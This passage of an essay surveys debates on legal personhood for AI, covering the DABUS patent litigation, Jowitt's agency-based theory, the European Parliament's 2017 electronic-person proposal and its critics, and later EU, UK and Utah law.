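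Jowitt comes closest to listing outward signs to look for in a machine in *La L3-37 Continue* (2023), a chapter on *Star Wars*. Jowitt writes that the droids appear to be of moral concern because they express emotion and disagreement, adapt to their surroundings, and seem to respond to pain. Chatbots can already produce expressions of emotion and disagreement in text, so these can't count for much by themselves.

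### DABUS and the right to be an inventor

Stephen Thaler created and owned DABUS, an AI system whose name is short for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience". In late 2018 he filed two British patent applications, backed by the Artificial Inventor Project. The law firm Ashurst explains that the project wanted to test the legal meaning of "inventor". According to NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023), the inventions were a food container and devices for attracting attention.

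Thaler claimed the patents as the owner of the machine, DABUS, but would not name himself as the inventor. His amended form, quoted in the judgment published by the law reporter ICLR, described the invention as "entirely and solely conceived by DABUS". Under the Patents Act 1977, a patent goes primarily to the inventor, or to someone with a better legal right to it, and an applicant must identify the person or persons he believes to be the inventor.

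The Intellectual Property Office treated the applications as withdrawn, and Thaler appealed. In 2021 all three Court of Appeal judges agreed that DABUS could not be an inventor because an inventor had to be a person. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, they disagreed on whether Thaler could apply anyway. Lord Justice Arnold and Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing held that he could not. Gowling WLG's *Patent applications must identify human inventors* explains that they found no general rule of law that would give him the rights. Birss, the third judge, would have let the applications proceed because Thaler had honestly stated who he believed the inventor was.

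The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Thaler's final appeal in December 2023. According to Jones (2024), in *Thaler v Comptroller [2023] UKSC 49*, the court held that an inventor must be a natural person and that DABUS is not a person at all, so Thaler had no inventor through whom to claim. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, said the court was interpreting the Act, not deciding whether machine-made inventions ought to be patentable. In a passage quoted in Cripps' *AI cannot be an inventor*, he added that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be an inventor using DABUS as a tool.

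Jowitt criticised this reasoning in a 2024 note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*. The Act defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of an invention, and Lord Kitchin relied on earlier cases to read "deviser" as a natural person. Jowitt traced those cases back to a judgment that contained no such requirement. He suggested that later judges might have inferred it from the judgment's use of "he", and pointed out that people call ships "she". In Australia, a judge had accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021 because "inventor" is an agent noun like "dishwasher", and such nouns can refer to things. An appeal court reversed that decision the next year, but it openly gave the policy reason that patents exist to reward people for their ingenuity. Jowitt wanted the British court to be equally open about policy, so that the law could keep pace with better machines and Parliament would see that it needed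 to consider the question.

Jowitt is probably right that the word "inventor" doesn't settle the matter. But he accepts that the Act seems to require an inventor to be a person of some kind, and DABUS was not a legal person. His criticism is more about the court's reasoning than about whether Thaler should have won.

### One right or a claim to personhood

Jowitt and Birss suggest that naming a machine as inventor could amount to granting it legal personality limited to that status. The machine could then transfer its right to someone else. Lawmakers would have only an instrumental reason for creating such a right.

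Personhood owed to an agent would not depend on inventing anything. Most human agents never invent anything, and a machine that does may not have chosen to or cared about the result. It may be an agent only in the grammatical sense, as a dishwasher is when it washes dishes. Thaler's claim to the patents also depended on his owning DABUS. If DABUS had been an agent with a right to freedom, his ownership would have been the first thing to challenge, and recognising DABUS as a person would have undermined his claim.

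Jowitt returned to inventorship when Parliament considered the Property (Digital Assets etc) Bill, which was meant to confirm that digital assets could be property. In evidence to a House of Lords committee, summarised in *Digital Assets* (Jowitt, 2025), he warned that classing an algorithm as property would imply that it could not be an active legal person and so could not conceive an invention, although the Intellectual Property Office had accepted in 2019 that algorithms could. He proposed either defining the assets covered by the bill more narrowly or adding a clause to protect any legal personality connected with inventing.

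The bill became law in December 2025 without such a clause. The Act provides only that a thing can be property even if it falls outside the two traditional categories, physical objects and rights enforceable in court. It doesn't declare every algorithm to be property, so the contradiction Jowitt feared seems avoidable. The Supreme Court had already ruled that a machine can't be an inventor under the Patents Act. If an algorithm did become an agent, Jowitt's theory implies that no property statute could validly deny it personhood. His extra clause would therefore matter mainly for machines that invent things without being agents.

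## Critics of electronic personhood and the laws proposed

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making some robots legal persons. The request is the last option listed in its non-binding resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Under that option, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots might in the long run become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Critics of AI personhood have been responding to that proposal since.

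### A proposal about compensation

Members of the European Parliament were worried about accident victims. If a robot learns from experience and then does something nobody foresaw, the victim may be unable to show that a manufacturer, owner or user was at fault, and the product-liability rules of the time required proof of a defect. The Parliament therefore asked the Commission to examine several remedies. Manufacturers or owners could be required to insure their robots, as drivers insure cars. A fund could compensate victims where no insurance did, and a public register could link each robot to its fund. The Parliament listed electronic personhood after these remedies.

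This is an instrumental reason for personhood, and it no longer applies if insurance and a fund pay every victim. The members did not suggest that robots had interests of their own. They defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take and carry out decisions without outside control, and added that it was "of a purely technological nature". A robot vacuum cleaner arguably has autonomy in this modest sense, although *Tool or Colleague*, an essay against AI personhood, calls the idea that robots have autonomy dubious. But the vacuum cleaner has no end of its own, which Jowitt's argument requires.

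An electronic person would owe money to human beings, whereas Jowitt's artificial agent would have a claim against them to freedom and well-being. Roman law shows how different these can be. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, notes that some writers on AI have looked for a model in the *peculium*, property that a master let a slave manage. It allowed slaves to do business although they were not legal persons. This helped commerce, but the master still owned the slave, which is what someone arguing from agency would object to.

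### Bryson, Diamantis and Grant

Later in 2017 Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published the critique Jowitt chose to answer. They accept that the law could make a robot a person. In their view, legal personhood is a fiction in which the law treats something as a person, whatever it really is, because doing so serves its purposes. Lawmakers can also grant some of a person's rights and duties without the others. Bryson and her colleagues would therefore ask, for each right or duty, whether giving it to robots would serve the law's purposes.

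The purposes they have in mind are to advance the material interests of existing legal persons and to enforce weighty moral rights and obligations. When equally weighty moral rights of humans and other beings conflict, they think the law should favor the humans. They admit that this is speciesism, but consider it mild.

They also accept that if robots had moral rights, or were on course to acquire them, giving them legal rights would serve the law's purposes, but they doubt this will happen. People disagree about what moral rights depend on, and in 2017 it was not widely accepted that any robot met a plausible standard. Even if engineers could build a machine that did, nobody is obliged to build it. Governments could ban the attempt, as with human cloning, or confine it to small individual projects. Bryson and her colleagues therefore call AI personhood morally unnecessary.

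Their main objection is that people would use robots to avoid liability. Their example is the International Tin Council, which several governments set up to intervene in the world tin market. The Council borrowed heavily and couldn't pay its debts when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors sued the member governments, but the House of Lords held in 1989 that the creditors' contracts were with the Council alone. A manufacturer could similarly give a risky job to a robot that was a legal person and leave anyone the robot injured to sue it. Courts can sometimes look behind a company to the people who control it, but they rarely do, and the Tin Council's creditors found no rule that allowed it.

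If a robot went on acting for years without instructions, there might also be nobody answerable for it. The law could make its maker put money in an account for it, but the money could run out. People who can't pay may still have to apologise or go to prison, and Bryson and her colleagues think such penalties would be unavailable or useless against a robot. It is also unclear who would speak for a robot in court. Ecuador gave its ecosystem legal rights and, because an ecosystem can't bring a case itself, had to let anyone in the country sue on its behalf.

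These objections seriously weaken the Parliament's proposal. Lawmakers could fix it by requiring electronic persons to carry enough insurance, but then the insurance, rather than their legal status, would cover the damage. Chesterman adds that American legislation on electronic transactions already lets software make contracts without being a person, so commerce doesn't need the new status either.

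### The open letter of 2018

In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create electronic persons (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed the letter, which called the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". UP' Magazine put the number of signatories at 220.

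Part of their complaint was technical. According to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, they thought the resolution rested on "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how they learn. They also argued that none of the available legal models, based on the human being, the company or the trust, fitted a robot. A company, for instance, has human beings who represent and direct it.

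A legislature can appoint human representatives for a legal person that has none, as New Zealand did for the Whanganui River. It would find it harder to supply people who stand to lose money when that legal person does harm, as a company's shareholders do. The signatories also warned that legal status for robots could breach human rights. That might well be true of the robots of 2018, but Jowitt could not accept it as a general rule, because on his account those rights belong to agents, whatever they are made of.

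The Commission published its own plans for AI in April 2018 and did not mention electronic personhood.

### Moral and functional grounds

Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects*, think much of this dispute comes from confusing two kinds of reasons for legal personhood. "Ontological" reasons concern what a machine is, and "functional" reasons concern what would happen if the law treated it as a person. The distinction is close to Chesterman's between inherent and instrumental reasons, but Bertolini and Episcopo use it to show that the reason for granting personhood changes what the law must do next. If a robot is a legal subject because of what it is, the law may have to protect its interests generally. If lawmakers only want to set aside some assets to pay claims, they can create a legal person for that purpose alone.

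Bertolini and Episcopo find no ontological reason to recognise current machines as persons. These machines have "weak autonomy", meaning that they choose how to reach a goal a human has set. "Strong autonomy" would mean choosing the goal. Software has become much more capable since 2022, but a program that works unsupervised for a day on a task somebody gave it is still weakly autonomous by this definition. Bertolini and Episcopo think functional reasons might nevertheless justify a limited personality for particular classes of machine. Jowitt's account also allows for such machines, as penumbral persons.

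Jowitt disagrees with Bertolini and Episcopo about how morality relates to law. They claim that even the most extreme natural lawyer would concede that the moral importance of a matter is not by itself a source of law. Jowitt concedes this for most rules, which Parliament still has to enact, but he doesn't clearly concede it for personhood. In his 2026 article, he objects to existing accounts because they treat recognition as a social fact separable from moral considerations.

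### Jowitt's reply to Bryson and colleagues

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant say that a legal person must be able to know and exercise its rights and must be subject to the sanctions that the law ordinarily applies to humans. Jowitt defends a broader view, on which agency alone is sufficient for legal personhood but not necessary. If a machine chose its own ends and pursued them, the difficulty of punishing it would be no reason to deny it rights. Babies are persons even though they can neither exercise their rights nor be punished.

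The claim that legal personhood is a fiction weakens Jowitt's argument less than one might expect, because Bryson and her colleagues count enforcing weighty moral rights among the fiction's purposes. If the PGC is sound, an artificial agent's rights are as weighty as anyone's, so by their own standard there would be a strong case for recognising the agent as a legal person.

They say that even if robots acquired moral rights, lawmakers should still check whether the robots' legal rights would conflict with those of existing persons before recognising those rights. Jowitt can't accept this order, because a conflict between two agents may affect whose interests prevail but not whether either counts as a person. Parents don't have to show that a new baby's interests are compatible with its siblings' before they register the birth. Nor could Jowitt accept a rule that humans win ties because they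 are human, although he might reach a similar result in practice if we were much surer that the humans were agents than that the robots were.

Two of their points still hold. One is that nobody has to build artificial agents. Jowitt argues for protecting agents once they exist but doesn't claim that anyone has a duty to create them, so a reader could accept every premise and still conclude that governments should forbid creating them. His argument also adds a reason for caution, because a company that created an agent by accident would own a person.

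The other issue is accountability, because showing that a machine is entitled to personhood doesn't show who will pay when it injures a pedestrian. Jowitt's theory helps a little. The PGC binds every agent, so an artificial agent would have duties as well as rights. It would also have ends, and therefore something to lose, so the threat of a sanction might deter it, as it could not deter a machine without ends. But deterrence doesn't compensate the pedestrian if the machine has no money.

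The best solution is to separate the machine's rights from its maker's liability. Employees are persons, and their employers still have to pay for much of the harm they do at work. A legislature could likewise recognise an artificial agent as a person and keep the manufacturer liable. The PGC may require a rule like this, since the pedestrian is an agent too and a law that left her without a remedy might breach her rights. Bryson and her colleagues still have good reason to worry about the politics, because companies might ask for a liability shield at the same time and legislators might grant it.

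### Jowitt's test for legislation

The AI article ends by assessing proposals then before the legislatures of the United Kingdom and the European Union. Jowitt asks whether they are compatible with recognising every noumenal agent as a legal person, regardless of its origins, and whether they are "future-proofed" in case AI becomes such an agent.

Applied to the 2017 resolution, this test gives a mixed result, though the application here is an inference from Jowitt's premises and not a report of his findings. The members left the door open. They thought that the autonomy of robots might call for a new legal category, and they ruled nothing out. (An earlier draft had gone further and asked whether robots should count as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects.)

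The European Parliament wanted a definition of smart robots that included "at least a minor physical support", so a software agent without a body might not qualify, however clearly it pursued its own ends. Parliament also wanted a guarantee that humans would have control over intelligent machines "at all times". That policy is sensible for tools, but it would put an agent with a right to freedom in something like permanent custody, and making the agent an electronic person with a compensation fund would not remedy this.

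### Europe and Britain after the resolution

In October 2020, the Parliament changed its mind and passed resolutions on AI ethics, civil liability and intellectual property that each rejected legal personality for AI. In the liability resolution, members wanted any reform to begin by clarifying that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". They reasoned that when an AI system does harm, someone has nearly always built, deployed or interfered with it. In the intellectual property resolution, they feared that legal personality for AI would reduce incentives for human creators.

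*Refusing to award legal personality to AI* quotes these passages and argues that the Parliament was wrong. Companies have no conscience either, and they are legal persons. It mainly argues that an injured consumer would be better off suing one local "digital person" than working out which of several developers and deployers, perhaps in different countries, was responsible. But the law can give consumers the benefit of one obvious defendant by making the seller or the manufacturer liable for the whole chain. The article also concedes that personality might help some people escape liability, perhaps with self-driving cars.

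Bertolini and Episcopo also object to the sweeping exclusion of 2020, because a limited personality might be useful for some class of machine. Jowitt's theory suggests a different objection. By mentioning *human* conscience, the members implied that a machine would have to resemble us to qualify, whereas Jowitt holds that it need only be an agent.

The EU has since addressed liability for AI without creating new legal persons. Its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. Courts may presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The current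 rules may still leave gaps for victims, but they weaken the 2017 argument for electronic persons.

The idea resurfaced in Britain in the summer of 2025, when the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, published a discussion paper on AI. According to the New Law Journal (2025), the commissioners observed that many legal problems with AI arise partly because it has no legal personality, but they proposed no specific reform. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality* quotes their view that it is "not clear presently" that any system is advanced enough to warrant legal personality. They expected lawmakers to consider the option more often if AI advanced quickly, and noted that different legal persons can have different bundles of rights and obligations.

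"Advanced enough" could mean highly capable or having ends of its own, and the difference matters for Jowitt. A trading program might be so capable that it would be convenient to let people sue it directly, yet have no ends of its own. An adviser looking for useful persons would pick that program, but Jowitt's argument would apply only to a machine that has ends, even if it is much less capable.

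Chesterman concludes that most states could give AI systems legal personality, but that none is obliged to and all should refrain for now. Jowitt can accept this as long as no AI system is an agent. If one were, he would have to reject the claim that no state is obliged to recognise it.

### Utah's statute and the two possibilities

Some American states have prohibited legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying personhood to AI, and North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person in 2023. Utah's House Bill 249, which became law on 20 March 2024, prohibits government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. The ban extends to animals, plants, land and bodies of water, so its sponsors were evidently also concerned about the rights-of-nature movement. The Institute for Family Studies favours legislative and judicial measures against AI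 personhood.

Jowitt and Colin Birss discuss the Utah law briefly in their Middle Templar article, *Can a Machine Be a Person* (2024). They say that "person" is such a loaded word that it might be better for legislatures than for courts to deal with machine personhood, and they give Utah as an example of a legislature doing so. They don't say whether Utah reached the right answer. The following analysis applies Jowitt's theory to the statute and does not report his opinion of it.

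If no AI system is an agent or appears to be one, Utah's ban denies AI systems nothing they are owed. They are then at most candidates for the penumbra, and Utah's legislators have chosen not to admit them. The ban is therefore valid law as far as AI is concerned, even if a different legislature might find a limited kind of AI personality useful.

The statute would still do badly on the other half of Jowitt's test, future-proofing, because it applies to AI as a category and makes no exception for a machine that turns out to be an agent. Jowitt says that the law must grant the status "should a threshold criterion be reached", which suggests that the duty begins when an agent exists and that the statute is not defective before then. One could argue instead that it is defective from the start, as a law ordering the execution of blue-eyed babies would be even in a country where everyone had brown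 eyes.

The statute's provision on animals might become a problem sooner than its provision on AI. Beyleveld and Pattinson place dolphins among the beings that perhaps behave like agents, and Jowitt's core of legal persons includes any being to whom we owe moral duties. If some animals belong in that core, Utah is already denying personhood to beings that its legislators were obliged to recognise, whether or not machines belong there too.

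If an AI system in Utah were an agent and needed legal personhood to have enforceable rights there, the ban would require officials to treat it as a thing, which the PGC forbids. On Jowitt's account, the ban would not be valid law for that system, though it would remain valid for rivers and for AI systems that were not agents. The legislature would have a duty to recognise the agent, and a judge who accepted Jowitt's theory would have to disregard the ban.

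A positivist judge could call the ban monstrous and still regard it as law until the legislature repealed it. The machine would remain property in the meantime. Even a judge who agreed with Jowitt would face practical problems that his theory doesn't solve, such as who may bring the case and which running copy of the software is the claimant.

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* points out that the American bans don't address whether non-persons may run a corporation. Somebody could perhaps set up a company, which is a legal person, and have AI agents make all its decisions. The company could own property and sue people. This might have been good enough for the Parliament's purposes in 2017 if the company had insurance. But this arrangement would not give an artificial agent what Jowitt thinks an agent is owed, because the rights would belong to the company, and its shareholders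 could delete the software and install something cheaper.
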